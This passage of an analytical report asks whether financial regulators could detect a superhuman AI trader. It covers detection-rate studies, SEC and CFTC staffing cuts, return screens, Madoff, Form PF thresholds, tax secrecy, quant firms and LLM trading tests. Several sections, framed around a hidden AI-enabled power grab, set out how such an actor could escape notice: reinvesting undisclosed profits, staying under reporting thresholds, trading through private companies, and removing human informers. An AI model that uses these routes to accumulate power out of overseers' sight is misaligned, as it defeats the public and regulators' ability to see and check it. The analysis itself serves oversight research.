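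It is hard to tell how much of this the rewards achieved. The model treats the programme as a variable that switches from zero to one in July 2010, so its estimated effect also includes the effects of anything else that changed around then. The SEC created its Market Abuse Unit that year, and federal prosecutors were using wiretaps against traders connected with the hedge fund Galleon. By 2016 the programme had produced more than 14,000 tips, but only about 1,000 concerned insider trading. It is still plausible that informers help, since a colleague may know why someone bought a share.

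The programme remains active, but its payouts vary a lot. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) lists awards of $255 million in fiscal 2024, $60 million in 2025 and more than $158 million in 2026. (The US government's fiscal year ends in September.) The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in fiscal 2025, according to its annual results, which the CLS Blue Sky Blog reproduced.

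Whistleblower rewards work only if someone knows about the scheme and would rather have the money than stay loyal, so they would be less effective against an actor that had replaced most of its staff with AI. If the trading were lawful, there would be no penalty from which to pay an informer.

### How the estimates could mislead

The method can also estimate kinds of violation that regulators don't usually catch. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš give the example of a regulator that prosecutes fund managers but never options traders. If both kinds of manipulator share some trait, such as a taste for risk, the model can use the fund manager cases to estimate how many options traders are manipulating prices too. But if a group of violators has nothing in common with the people in the court records, the model has no basis for counting them. This might be true of a new AI-driven form of manipulation,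 in which case the true detection rate would be lower than the estimate.

Another weak point is the assumption that certain facts affect detection but not the decision to break the law. Patel and Putniņš include unusual trading volume just before an announcement among these facts, arguing that insiders can neither control nor easily predict it. That is doubtful for an insider whose own orders make up much of the volume. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that insiders trade less aggressively when the legal risk rises, which suggests that they consider how their trades will look. The estimates barely changed when Patel and Putniņš relaxed such assumptions one at a time, but this is less reassuring if several are wrong at once.

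The imaginary population also makes the problem look easier than it is, because the authorities catch 90% of one group, so the researcher can see almost everyone in it. Real markets may have no such group, and the estimate would then depend more on the curve the researchers chose to link traits to probabilities. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš tried four alternatives and found that most variables had much the same effects.

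They also had less independent evidence than 184 instances might suggest, because all of them came from eight legal cases. To test the model, they left out each case in turn and checked whether the model could predict it from the other seven. Given one prosecuted closing price and one ordinary one, the model ranked the prosecuted one as more likely to be manipulated about 90% of the time. This shows that the model recognises the sort of manipulation that regulators prosecute well, but no test of this kind can check its estimate of the manipulation they miss.

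Both studies are also old. Their data end before regulators had the complete Consolidated Audit Trail, and before traders had today's AI.

### Twenty violations instead of one

Even a low detection rate can be dangerous for someone who keeps breaking the law. If each violation has a probability *p* of detection, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one detection in *n* violations is

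1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If authorities catch 15% of violations, a trader who commits 20 has a 96% chance of being caught at least once. If they catch one in 309, the lower estimate for closing-price manipulation, the chance is about 6%. A manipulator would then have to mark the close about 1,000 times to face a 96% risk.

Repeated abuse can be safer than the formula suggests, however, because real violations are not independent. A method that escaped notice once will often escape it again, since the screens, the brokers and the trader's habits stay the same. Suppose half of all insider traders are careless and face a 29% chance of detection each time, while the other half are careful and face a 1% chance. The average is still 15%. After 20 violations, the authorities have almost certainly caught the careless traders but only 18% of the careful ones, or about 59% overall instead of the 96% the formula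 gives. The group that American prosecutors charged in May 2026 had allegedly traded ahead of nearly 30 deals. If each deal had carried an independent 15% chance of detection, the group would have had less than a 1% chance of trading on that many without being caught.

Repetition can also make detection more likely than the formula suggests. In a trader-based screen, the twentieth well-timed trade adds to the evidence from the other nineteen. When investigators catch someone once, they also go through that person's other trades, which is how eight legal cases could yield 184 manipulated closing prices, an average of 23 each. A repeat offender may therefore go unnoticed for years and then have many past trades exposed at once.

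The 15% also refers to announcements rather than people. If five insiders traded before a merger and prosecutors charged one, the merger counts as detected even though the other four escaped. An individual insider's risk of being caught may therefore be lower than 15%.

Neither detection rate applies to lawful trading. In the formula, *n* is the number of violations, so it is zero for a fund that trades only lawfully, however many trades it makes. The studies contain no estimate of how often lawful trading leads to an inquiry. The formula would matter to an AI-equipped actor mainly if its trading included some crimes, such as occasionally trading on clients' secrets.

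### Fewer cases and fewer staff

The SEC brought 31 insider-trading cases and 15 manipulation cases in fiscal 2025, compared with 34 and 17 the year before, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026). Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen (2026) give slightly higher counts for the past five years because they include proceedings that follow from earlier cases.

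| Fiscal year | All SEC actions | Insider trading | Market manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 697 | 28 | 31 |
| 2022 | 761 | 43 | 35 |
| 2023 | 784 | 32 | 24 |
| 2024 | 583 | 35 | 19 |
| 2025 | 456 | 32 | 16 |

In November 2026 the SEC (2026) reported a further fall, to 348 actions in fiscal 2026. Insider-trading cases seem to have held up better than the total. *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture Of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* (Huffman, Jindra and Johannesson, 2026) estimated that they made up about 10% of the 93 actions from October to March and 22% of the 60 from April to June. That is roughly 22 cases in nine months, even though a government shutdown slowed the start of the fiscal year. The SEC also suspended trading in the shares of Asia-based companies 13 times over suspected manipulation.

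The agencies have fewer people to do this work. The CFTC, which oversees futures and most swaps, had 708 full-time staff at the end of fiscal 2024 and 543 in April 2026, a fall of 23%, according to FIA's *CFTC chief defends oversight as Congress presses on insider trading risks* (2026). The CFTC also had only one commissioner instead of the usual five. The SEC has lost hundreds of enforcement employees in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*.

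Both agencies say they are doing more with fewer resources. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, told Congress that automation, AI and better surveillance systems were helping his staff find suspicious trading faster. He still called more funding "absolutely critical" and planned to expand the agency to 650 employees, partly because it expects to take on more oversight of crypto. The SEC has set up an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics ("super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI). WilmerHale expects the office to spot anomalies earlier and speed up document review.

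The SEC also rejects case counts as a measure of success. Its current leaders say their predecessors inflated the count with cases that protected nobody, including 95 actions since fiscal 2022 against firms that had failed to keep employees' messages. They are partly right, because much of the fall in the total is unrelated to market abuse. But manipulation cases, one of the SEC's stated priorities, fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025. Some of that fall came before the current leaders took over, and fraud cases can take two years or more to build, so the effect of their own choices may not show for a while.

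Case counts can't show whether the software makes up for the lost staff, because they would fall whether the SEC caught less abuse or there was less to catch. Both detection studies linked larger budgets to more detection, which is a reason to worry about cuts. But they measured spending rather than staff numbers, and their data come from years when a regulator had to pay people to read documents that AI can now sort.

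Britain's Financial Conduct Authority calculates a market cleanliness statistic, which is the share of takeover announcements with an abnormal price movement in the two days before. If insiders are trading on leaks, prices should often move before the news, whether or not anyone is prosecuted. The statistic is only a rough guide, because a price can also rise when a newspaper correctly guesses that a bid is coming. It also doesn't capture insiders who buy slowly enough not to move the price, or people who profit from anything other than takeovers.

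## Screens for returns that look too good

The methods described so far start from a suspicious trade or price. A regulator can also start from a trader's total profit and ask how plausible it is. This seems a better way to find a superhuman trader, whose individual trades may all look ordinary, and a regulator using statistical tests on returns would spot such a trader quickly. But regulators built these screens to find managers who invent their profits, and many firms that trade only their own money don't have to report returns.

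### Telling skill from luck

Analysts usually judge returns by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns (their volatility). The risk-free rate is roughly what short-term government debt pays. If a fund earns an average of 14% a year with 5% volatility, and government debt pays 4%, the fund's Sharpe ratio is (14 − 4) / 5, or 2. The US stock market's ratio has been roughly 0.4 over the long run.

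A fund with no skill can have a few good years by luck, so the length of the record matters too. If returns in different years are independent, the uncertainty in their average shrinks with the square root of the number of years. Dividing the average by its uncertainty gives a test statistic:

*t* ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)

For the fund above, the score after three years is 2 × 1.73, or about 3.5. A fund with no skill has about a 0.13% chance of scoring above 3. Among 10,000 such funds, about 13 would score above 3 by luck, and a regulator that treated this as proof of anything would be wrong about all of them. The chance that even one of the 10,000 would score above 5 is about 0.3%.

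| Annual Sharpe ratio | Time to reach a score of 3 | Time to reach a score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 years | 100 years |
| 1 | 9 years | 25 years |
| 2 | 2 years and 3 months | 6 years and 3 months |
| 5 | about 4 months | 1 year |
| 10 | about 5 weeks | 3 months |

Proving that a good investor's skill is real may take longer than the investor's career, but a superhuman investor could stand out within a few months. The formula is unreliable with a handful of observations, so an analyst who wanted an answer after five weeks would need daily returns. Regulators usually get monthly returns, often long after the period they cover.

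A high score can also mislead. A fund that mostly holds shares will score well in a long boom, so the analyst should test only its excess return, the profit beyond what its level of risk would normally earn. A fund that sells insurance against market crashes may earn a steady 1% a month for years, with a very high Sharpe ratio, and then lose half its money in a week.

Managers can also inflate their Sharpe ratio by smoothing their reported returns. If a manager reports the average of this month's and last month's true returns, the long-run average doesn't change, but the measured volatility falls by about 29%, which raises a Sharpe ratio of 1 to about 1.4.

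### Madoff and the telephone call nobody made

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud in which a manager pays earlier investors with later investors' money. One fund that invested with him reported returns of about 10% a year from 1990 to 2008, with volatility of only about 2.5%. If the risk-free rate averaged around 4%, the fund's Sharpe ratio was about 2.4 and its test statistic after nearly 18 years was about 10. Luck could not explain such a record, so Madoff had to be extraordinarily skilled, have an unfair advantage, or be making the numbers up.

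Harry Markopolos, who worked with options at a firm in Boston, concluded that Madoff's reported returns were probably invented. Madoff claimed to buy the shares of large companies and use options to limit both gains and losses. That strategy should have lost money in many of the months when shares fell. But Madoff reported losses in only three of the 87 months Markopolos first examined, while the S&P 500 fell in 28. Markopolos also calculated that the exchange didn't have enough of the relevant options to protect the sums Madoff was said to manage. He gave the SEC versions of his complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The 2005 version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs.

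In 2009, the SEC's Inspector General reviewed the agency's failure to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud. JURIST's *SEC inspector general report details Madoff investigation errors* (2009) describes six complaints between 1992 and 2008 and quotes the finding that the SEC "never took the necessary, but basic, steps" to establish whether Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. Examiners drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for independent trading data but never sent it because they thought the response would take too long to review.

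The most useful check would have been a call to the Depository Trust Company, which keeps the central record of who holds American shares. In January 2005 it held less than $18 million of large-company shares for Madoff, while the statements of one client fund showed about $2.5 billion. Madoff gave SEC staff his account number there when they questioned him in 2006. He later told the Inspector General that he had expected them to call and the fraud to end. According to ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says*, investigators found that for perhaps 13 years his firm had made none of the trades it claimed.

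Madoff ran out of cash when investors frightened by the financial crisis asked for about $7 billion back. In December 2008 he confessed to his sons, who told the authorities. His clients' statements showed about $65 billion at the time, most of which had never existed.

SEC examiners mostly suspected Madoff of front-running, or trading ahead of customers' orders. They assumed his profits were real and looked for an unlawful source. A secretive AI trader would face much the same inquiry, except that a call to the depository would confirm that the shares were there. It also wouldn't go bankrupt when its investors wanted their money back.

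### The Aberrational Performance Inquiry

In 2009 the SEC began building a system to search the monthly returns of thousands of hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment pools for institutions and wealthy people. It called the project the Aberrational Performance Inquiry. Officials wouldn't explain exactly how the system worked, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in The Reformed Broker's *The Aberrational Performance Taskforce* (2011).

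Some of the SEC's criteria are public. In March 2011 its head of enforcement, Robert Khuzami, told Congress that the agency was looking for funds that steadily beat market indexes by 3%. According to Financier Worldwide's *SEC aberrational performance inquiry using data-driven tools to uncover adviser misconduct*, the SEC later said it had no fixed threshold and looked for both very high returns and returns that stayed steady while markets were unstable. It also compared a fund's returns with what the fund's stated strategy could be expected to earn.

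By December 2011 the SEC had a chart of about 100 suspicious funds. Greed and Capitalism's *SEC Ups Its Game to Identify Rogue Firms* (2011), a repost of the Journal's report, describes some as beating the market by a wide margin and others as earning modest returns without a losing month. The SEC was also extending the search to mutual funds and private equity, for a total of more than 20,000 funds.

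The SEC announced four cases that month. In one, it accused Michael Balboa of conspiring with two brokers to inflate the value of the Millennium Global Emerging Credit Fund, which reported $844 million of assets at its peak. (The fund was unrelated to the Millennium that Jane Street sued.) The brokers were supposed to supply independent prices for assets that rarely traded, such as Nigerian warrants. A jury convicted Balboa of fraud in 2013.

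In the seventh case, brought in October 2012, the SEC (2012) accused Yorkville Advisors, a firm that had once managed $1 billion, of overvaluing its investments and collecting at least $10 million in excess fees. Bruce Karpati, the head of the unit responsible, said the analytics had put Yorkville "front and center on our radar screen". But in March 2018 a federal judge rejected most of the case. The judge found that the SEC either lacked evidence for its claims or had misinterpreted the evidence it had, according to SEC Actions' *SEC, Yorkville Advisors Stipulate To Dismissal of Action Against Adviser*. The two sides then agreed to drop the rest.

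In a December speech, *Enforcement Priorities in the Alternative Space*, Karpati (2012) still counted seven cases from a search of thousands of advisers. They involved misused fund assets, false valuations, misstated returns and undisclosed dealings with related parties. These are all ways of cheating a fund's investors, and none is simply earning too much.

### Bollen and Pool's warning signs

Some suspicious return patterns come from smoothing. A manager who fears withdrawals may report gains at once but spread a loss over several months, so one slightly bad month tends to follow another. In *Conditional Return Smoothing in the Hedge Fund Industry* (2008), the economists Nicolas Bollen and Veronika Pool found that this pattern was a leading indicator of fraud.

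Another warning sign is that hedge funds as a group report far more tiny gains than tiny losses, as though many managers had nudged a return of −0.1% up to +0.1%. Bollen and Pool found that this gap disappears in the three months before an audit. It is also absent among funds that invest in liquid assets, whose market prices leave managers little room to inflate valuations. Skill at avoiding losses is unlikely to disappear before each audit, so misreporting is the more likely explanation.

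*Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud* (Bollen and Pool, 2012) is the fullest test of these screens. It covers 195 "problem" funds that had faced SEC action or investor lawsuits, and 8,575 others, between 1994 and 2008. The flags included too few losing months, too many repeated numbers (people who invent figures tend to reuse them) and returns unrelated to the markets a fund might invest in. The last flag caught 51% of the funds charged with reporting violations but also 23% of the funds without known problems, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud*.

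A flagged fund was therefore more likely than average to be fraudulent, but still probably innocent. About 1,970 funds were flagged, or 23 per cent of 8,575. Even if all 195 problem funds had been charged with reporting violations, only about 99 of them would have been flagged, so only about one in twenty flagged funds would have been a known case. Some of the others may have been undetected frauds, as Bollen suggested in Vanderbilt University's *How to Catch a Hedge Fund Cheater* (2011), but the data can't show how many.

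Hedge funds choose whether to report to the commercial databases that researchers use, and they can later revise the returns they reported, which makes the data less reliable. Patton, Ramadorai and Streatfield (2011) describe a fund whose reported return for October 2008 put it in the top tenth of all funds. Three months later, the fund revised the figure to a large loss, and it closed the following July.

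Oversight seems to make hedge fund managers more honest. The SEC required most hedge fund advisers to register from 2006, but a court threw out the rule that same year. Dimmock and Gerken studied the rule and its reversal and found that oversight reduced misreporting.

### When the profits are real

A superhuman trader's record would probably raise several of these flags, and it might look a lot like Madoff's. It would have few losing months and little correlation with the market, because the profits would come from forecasting rather than from holding shares as they rose.

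An examiner would then check whether the profits were genuine by asking the custodian what the fund held, asking outsiders what those holdings were worth, and matching a sample of trades with the exchanges' records. These checks would expose a fraud like Madoff's within days, but the superhuman trader would pass them because its profits would be real.

A screen for returns that look too good also works only on returns that somebody has reported. Fraudsters have to publish theirs to attract new money, but the actor in a hidden power grab could grow by reinvesting its own profits and would have good reason not to disclose them.

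### Who has to report

Most large American hedge fund managers have had to register with the SEC since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Registered advisers whose private funds hold at least $150 million must currently file Form PF, a confidential report on the funds' size, borrowing and returns. A private fund is essentially one that either has no more than 100 investors or admits only wealthy and institutional ones. Most advisers file once a year, within four months of year-end, while those with at least $1.5 billion in hedge funds file every quarter. A smaller fund's profits from January can therefore reach the SEC as late as the end of April the following year.

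In April 2026, the SEC and the CFTC proposed raising the filing threshold for Form PF to $1 billion. This would excuse about half of the current filers, while the rest would still account for more than 90% of private funds' assets (Morgan Lewis, *SEC and CFTC Propose Amendments to Form PF to Reduce Reporting Burdens*, 2026). The share of SEC-registered private fund advisers that must file would fall from about 70% to 40% (Croke Fairchild, *Form PF*, 2026). The threshold for a large hedge fund adviser would rise from $1.5 billion to $10 billion (*SEC and CFTC Jointly Propose Amendments to Reduce Private Fund Reporting Burdens*).

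The proposal makes sense for an agency worried about financial crises, because small funds seldom cause them. It makes less sense for catching fraud. Karpati warned in 2012 that a disproportionate share of hedge fund fraud happens at smaller advisers. The proposal would also reduce early warning of the scenario considered here. Anyone hoping to shift the balance of power would need far more than $1 billion, but a fund that started with $150 million and doubled every year would take nearly three years to reach $1 billion.

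In February 2024, the agencies had adopted changes in the opposite direction, requiring more detail on funds' ownership, strategies and exposures. They have now delayed these changes four times. CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026), signed on August 31, moved the compliance date from October 2026 to July 2027 while the agencies considered comments on the April proposal. Morrison Foerster's *Form PF Amendments Compliance Date Extension* (2026) explains that managers can keep using the older form until then.

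All these rules apply to people who manage other people's money. A proprietary trading firm, which trades its owners' money, does not file Form PF. Many such firms are registered as brokers or dealers and send the SEC financial reports that include their income. But these reports exist mainly to show that a firm can pay its debts, and a regulator checking for that has no reason to worry about a firm that is too profitable. In 2024 the SEC adopted a rule requiring more of the largest traders to register as dealers, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that November, and the SEC dropped its appeal a few months later.

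Family offices, which invest a single family's fortune, are also exempt from registering as advisers. They can be very large. Archegos, a family office, cost its banks about $10 billion when it collapsed in 2021.

A company can also trade with its own cash, and this may be the most natural arrangement for an AI developer. If its shares are listed, it must publish audited accounts every year, and investors would want to know about a large gain that didn't come from selling software. A private American company generally doesn't have to publish accounts. The Investment Company Act of 1940 may require a company that comes to hold mostly securities to register as an investment fund, but it exempts private companies with no more than 100 owners.

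### Profits on a tax return

Real profits normally have to appear on a tax return, even if no securities regulator sees them. A corporation that made $10 billion from trading would owe the US government about $2.1 billion, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would be unlikely to overlook the payment. But the SEC screens investment returns for overstated profits and the IRS checks tax returns for understated ones, so a trader who accurately reported enormous profits would give neither agency much to investigate. The IRS pursued investors in Renaissance's Medallion fund for years, but the dispute was about the tax rate on their gains.

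Tax information also arrives late. A corporation may not have to file its return on profits from January 2026 until October 2027. It must pay estimated tax every quarter in the meantime, but those payments show only an amount, not how the company earned the money. Many investment firms are partnerships, which pass their profits on to their owners' returns. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the IRS audit rate for large partnerships had fallen below 0.5%.

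Even if a tax inspector noticed something strange, federal law would usually forbid the inspector from telling the SEC. Congress tightened the secrecy of tax returns in 1976, after President Nixon's White House tried to use them against political enemies. Prosecutors investigating a crime unrelated to tax can ask a judge for someone's returns, but they need reasonable cause to believe a crime occurred.

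## What the record of quantitative trading firms shows

A few trading firms have for years earned profits that looked impossible but were real. Most are quantitative firms, which use computers to find statistical patterns in prices and other data and trade on them. Their history is the closest thing we have to a test of whether anyone would notice a superhuman trader. Outsiders generally found out that these firms were making extraordinary amounts of money, but they learned it from lenders, lawsuits, company accounts and a Senate inquiry rather than from market surveillance. They learned much less about how the firms did it.

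### The Medallion fund

The mathematician Jim Simons founded Renaissance Technologies, whose Medallion fund began trading in 1988. Over the next three decades the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after, and made more than $100 billion in trading gains. These figures come from Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*, as quoted in Livewire Markets' *How Warren Buffett has trounced "the world's greatest hedge fund manager"*. The 66% is a simple average of yearly returns, although 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Greatest Fund Ever* (2026), which gives 66.1% and 39.9%, calls its figures compound growth rates. Bradford Cornell, an emeritus finance professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put the compound rate before fees at about 63%.

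The returns before and after fees differ so much because the fund charges 5% of assets and 44% of profits, according to Freenance's *Renaissance Technologies*. But the investors are Renaissance's own current and former staff, so much of the fee goes back to the same people. The return before fees therefore better reflects what the group as a whole earned.

Medallion had no losing year before fees in its first 31 years. Cornell told Institutional Investor that he had read thousands of papers on investment performance and had "never seen anything like it" (*Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*). Medallion's yearly returns give a Sharpe ratio of about 2 and score about 11 on the test for luck described in the previous section. Madoff's invented returns scored about 10, so the test rules out luck in both cases but doesn't distinguish skill from fraud.

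Renaissance guards its methods closely. Employees sign lifetime non-disclosure agreements, and the fund takes no outside investors, according to Acquired's *Renaissance Technologies*, a podcast episode on the firm's history. The fund's full yearly returns became public only with Zuckerman's book. But its success was never much of a secret. The magazine *Alpha* estimated that Simons earned $1.5 billion in 2005, and by then competitors had been trying to work out his methods for years.

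The firm also keeps Medallion small, at about $10 billion, and pays the surplus out to its investors. Zuckerman, quoted in The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, lists this willingness to cap the fund among the reasons for its success, along with plentiful cheap borrowing. Renaissance also runs larger funds for outsiders, which trade more slowly. Cornell found their returns "relatively mundane and in no way comparable to Medallion", as Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* reports. Renaissance would presumably have let Medallion grow tenfold if it could still have earned 66%.

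### Sixty options and a tax dispute

Medallion borrowed partly through basket options. A bank bought a portfolio of shares in its own name, mostly with its own money, and the fund bought an option whose value rose and fell with that portfolio. Renaissance's computers ordered the trades and the bank's systems carried them out within milliseconds, though Renaissance described its role as making recommendations. After a little more than a year, the fund exercised the option and reported the profit as a long-term gain, even though the shares in the portfolio had been traded constantly. Long-term gains were taxable at about 15% instead of 35%.

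The IRS objected to arrangements of this kind in a 2010 memorandum that named no fund, and tax secrecy kept the dispute out of public view. The public learned the details in July 2014, when the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations released a report based on documents from the banks and the firm. Since 1999, Deutsche Bank and Barclays had sold hedge funds 199 basket options and earned $1.1 billion from them. Sixty of the options, each held for over a year, had made Medallion about $34.2 billion, according to the magazine Financial Advisor. A 20-percentage-point difference in the tax rate on that sum comes to about $6.8 billion.

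Renaissance argued that the options were lawful and had a real business purpose, because they limited how much the fund could lose. In September 2021 its current and former executives agreed to pay the IRS up to $7 billion, including interest and penalties. Simons paid a further $670 million.

The two banks knew about the trades from the start, but they earned fees on them and had little reason to complain. Tax inspectors took about a decade to challenge the arrangement and another decade to settle the dispute, which was always about how to tax the profits. Neither the Senate report nor the settlement revealed how Medallion forecast prices, because nobody investigating the tax needed to know.

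### Jane Street's profits and who reports them

Jane Street, the proprietary trading firm that the Indian regulator accused of manipulation, now earns far more than Medallion. Anirban Sen of Reuters reports that it took in $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025, against about $12.2 billion at its competitor Citadel Securities, and made a profit of $10.3 billion on revenue of $16.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reports that the firm, with only 3,500 employees, beat JPMorgan, which had the next highest trading revenue in 2025, by 11%.

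Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in roughly a decade. Its revenue for the year to mid-August still exceeded $40 billion, as Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026) report in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*. These totals include gains on stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic, so they overstate what the firm earns from trading skill.

The press got almost all of these numbers from unnamed people or from documents prepared for lenders. The July loss came out because Jane Street had to tell new lenders about it while refinancing its debt, according to PPC Land's *Jane Street loses 15bn as leveraged AI bets collapse in July*. The refinancing moved about $11 billion of debt from public markets to a small group of private investors, so fewer people will see the accounts in future. Wallstreetcn's report on the July loss says the firm was willing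 to pay noticeably higher interest to disclose less.

British company law also requires Jane Street's London partnership to file accounts, which showed a profit of $1.86 billion to divide among eight members, as McMurray (2026) reports in *Jane Street's UK pay*. A private American firm with no debt and no British partnership would publish neither accounts like these nor the financial information that firms disclose when they borrow.

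### The lawsuit that gave away a strategy

In early 2024 two Jane Street traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, moved to the hedge fund group Millennium. Jane Street sued them and Millennium on April 12. It claimed the traders had taken an "immensely valuable" strategy, but blacked out most of its description. A hearing a week later revealed that the strategy involved Indian options and had made $1 billion in 2023, a disclosure BNN Bloomberg (2024) calls inadvertent. The publicity drew the attention of India's regulator, as *Sebi unravels Jane Street's 'sinister' trades* recounts, and led to the inquiry described earlier.

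Jane Street had no direct evidence of what Millennium was trading. It inferred that Millennium was copying its strategy because its own profits had fallen by half, and it argued that only a new competitor could explain the drop. If it was right, one trader detected another within about two months, long before any regulator had acted.

The defendants disputed the inference. Jane Street blamed them for more than $150 million of lost profits in February and March, but Schadewald replied that he and Spottiswood had made only about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024). Both figures could be right, because a competitor who bids up the price can reduce a rival's profit by much more than it earns itself. The defendants did more damage to Jane Street's argument in a later filing, where they said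 that the firm's India options team had posted record results in the months after the two men left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street's India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024). The parties settled that December on confidential terms, according to Claims Journal (2024), so no court decided who was right.

Even if Jane Street was right, it knew whom to suspect because two of its traders had just left. A firm whose profits fell because of an unfamiliar AI would have no such lead.

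### High-Flyer and Situational Awareness

High-Flyer is the closest existing match to an AI developer with its own trading operation. The firm uses machine learning to choose Chinese shares, and its co-founder Liang Wenfeng also founded DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that High-Flyer managed more than 70 billion yuan (about $10 billion) and that its funds returned about 57% on average in 2025. The main index of mainland Chinese shares rose by about 18% that year.

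That was an excellent year, but Lingjun, a Chinese competitor without a famous AI laboratory, did even better. High-Flyer has also had bad years, and in December 2021 it publicly apologised to investors for heavy losses. Nothing in this record suggests that DeepSeek's models gave its founder's funds a unique advantage. However, High-Flyer manages clients' money, so its published returns reveal little about trading that its owners might do for themselves.

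Situational Awareness is an AI fund in a different sense. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2024 to bet on companies he expected to profit from AI progress. It gained about 200% in 2025. On July 24, 2026, Aschenbrenner told investors that it had gained another 439% in the first half of the year. The fund had borrowed enough to hold positions worth about four times its own money. When AI shares fell, its banks demanded more collateral, and on July 30 and 31 it had to sell all its public shares to the hedge fund Citadel at a steep discount.

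Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. (These figures are consistent with the 439% gain: $100 grew to $539 by the end of June, then shrank to about $189.) Estimates of the fund's peak holdings range from about $20 billion to $45 billion, partly because some reports count only investors' money and others include borrowed money. Jane Street's $2.5 billion investment grew to $10 billion, then lost up to $7 billion in July, according to eFinancialCareers. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that by November, Aschenbrenner was considering borrowing again.

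This fund was well known in finance, but few people found its 439% gain in six months suspicious, because the AI boom could explain it. Aschenbrenner had published a 165-page essay on why he expected AI to advance so quickly, and AI shares had clearly soared.

The SEC subpoenaed Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America about the fund, according to *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money* (Dina, 2026). The subpoenas became public only on August 24, after the crash, though the SEC may have started asking earlier. The fund's losses, unlike its gains, produced a crisis that the agency could hardly ignore.

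### Language models with money to trade

Situational Awareness relied on human judgement about AI, so its record doesn't show whether AI models can beat the market themselves. Public tests of that have so far been short. In the best known, Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts for 17 days, ending on November 3, 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost the most. Bitcoin's price ended the period roughly where it had started.

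The winning result could easily have been luck. If a program with no skill runs an account whose value typically moves by 5% a day, the account will typically be up or down about 21% after 17 days (5% times the square root of 17). The best of six such accounts will be up about 26% on average.

Nof1's second contest, which used American shares, ended in December 2025. An anonymous entrant made about 12% in two weeks and beat all the named models. Elon Musk then revealed that it was an unreleased version of Grok, his company xAI's model. Two weeks is again too short to rule out luck.

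Researchers have run somewhat longer tests. *StockBench* (2025) gave models a simulated $100,000 to invest in 20 large American companies over about four months. The best model beat an equal investment in all 20 by around two percentage points. The return on a portfolio that holds the same shares in different proportions might typically differ from that benchmark by 5 percentage points over a year, or about 3 over four months, so a two-point lead is weak evidence of skill. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 models for 50 days on live prices of American shares and prediction-market contracts, and found that the models people rated highest as chatbots were not reliably the best traders.

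Longer tests have to use old prices, which the model may have learned about in training. A model whose training text includes accounts of the 2020 crash may do well in a simulation of 2020 even if it can't forecast. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) retested published language-model strategies on about two decades of data for over 100 shares, and found that most of their reported advantage disappeared.

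All these tests used models from 2025, which are far weaker than today's. The tests were also much too short to be statistically conclusive, since even an excellent trader with a Sharpe ratio of 2 needs more than two years to reach a score of 3. In addition, any firm can rent a public model, and competition between the renters soon removes whatever profit its forecasts could bring. A model that only one company has would not face that competition, and its results would not appear in any public test unless the company entered it.

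### How much money a strategy can use

The size of the market limits even a perfect strategy. A strategy's capacity is the amount of money it can use before price impact consumes its profit, and traders estimate that impact with the square-root law:

price impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

If a share typically moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume pushes the price by about 0.2%, and an order for 10% of the volume pushes it by about 0.6%. In the one-round version of Kyle's model, impact is proportional to order size, so the larger order would move the price ten times as much as the smaller one. The square-root relationship has no fully accepted explanation, but the evidence for it is good. Yuki Sato and Kiyoshi Kanazawa of Kyoto University examined eight years of account-level data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange and found that impact grew very nearly with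 the square root of order size for every share they studied.

The law also shows how capacity depends on skill. Suppose shares worth $500 million change hands each day in a company whose price typically moves 2%, and an AI correctly expects the price to rise by 0.2%. It should keep buying until its own orders have pushed the price up by 0.2%, which happens when it has bought $5 million, or 1% of the day's volume. Because the price rises as the AI buys, it pays an average of two-thirds of the final increase. That leaves a profit of one-third of 0.2% on $5 million, or about $3,300, before the cost of selling again. If the AI correctly expects a rise of 0.4%, it can buy four times as much and make eight times the profit, or about $27,000.

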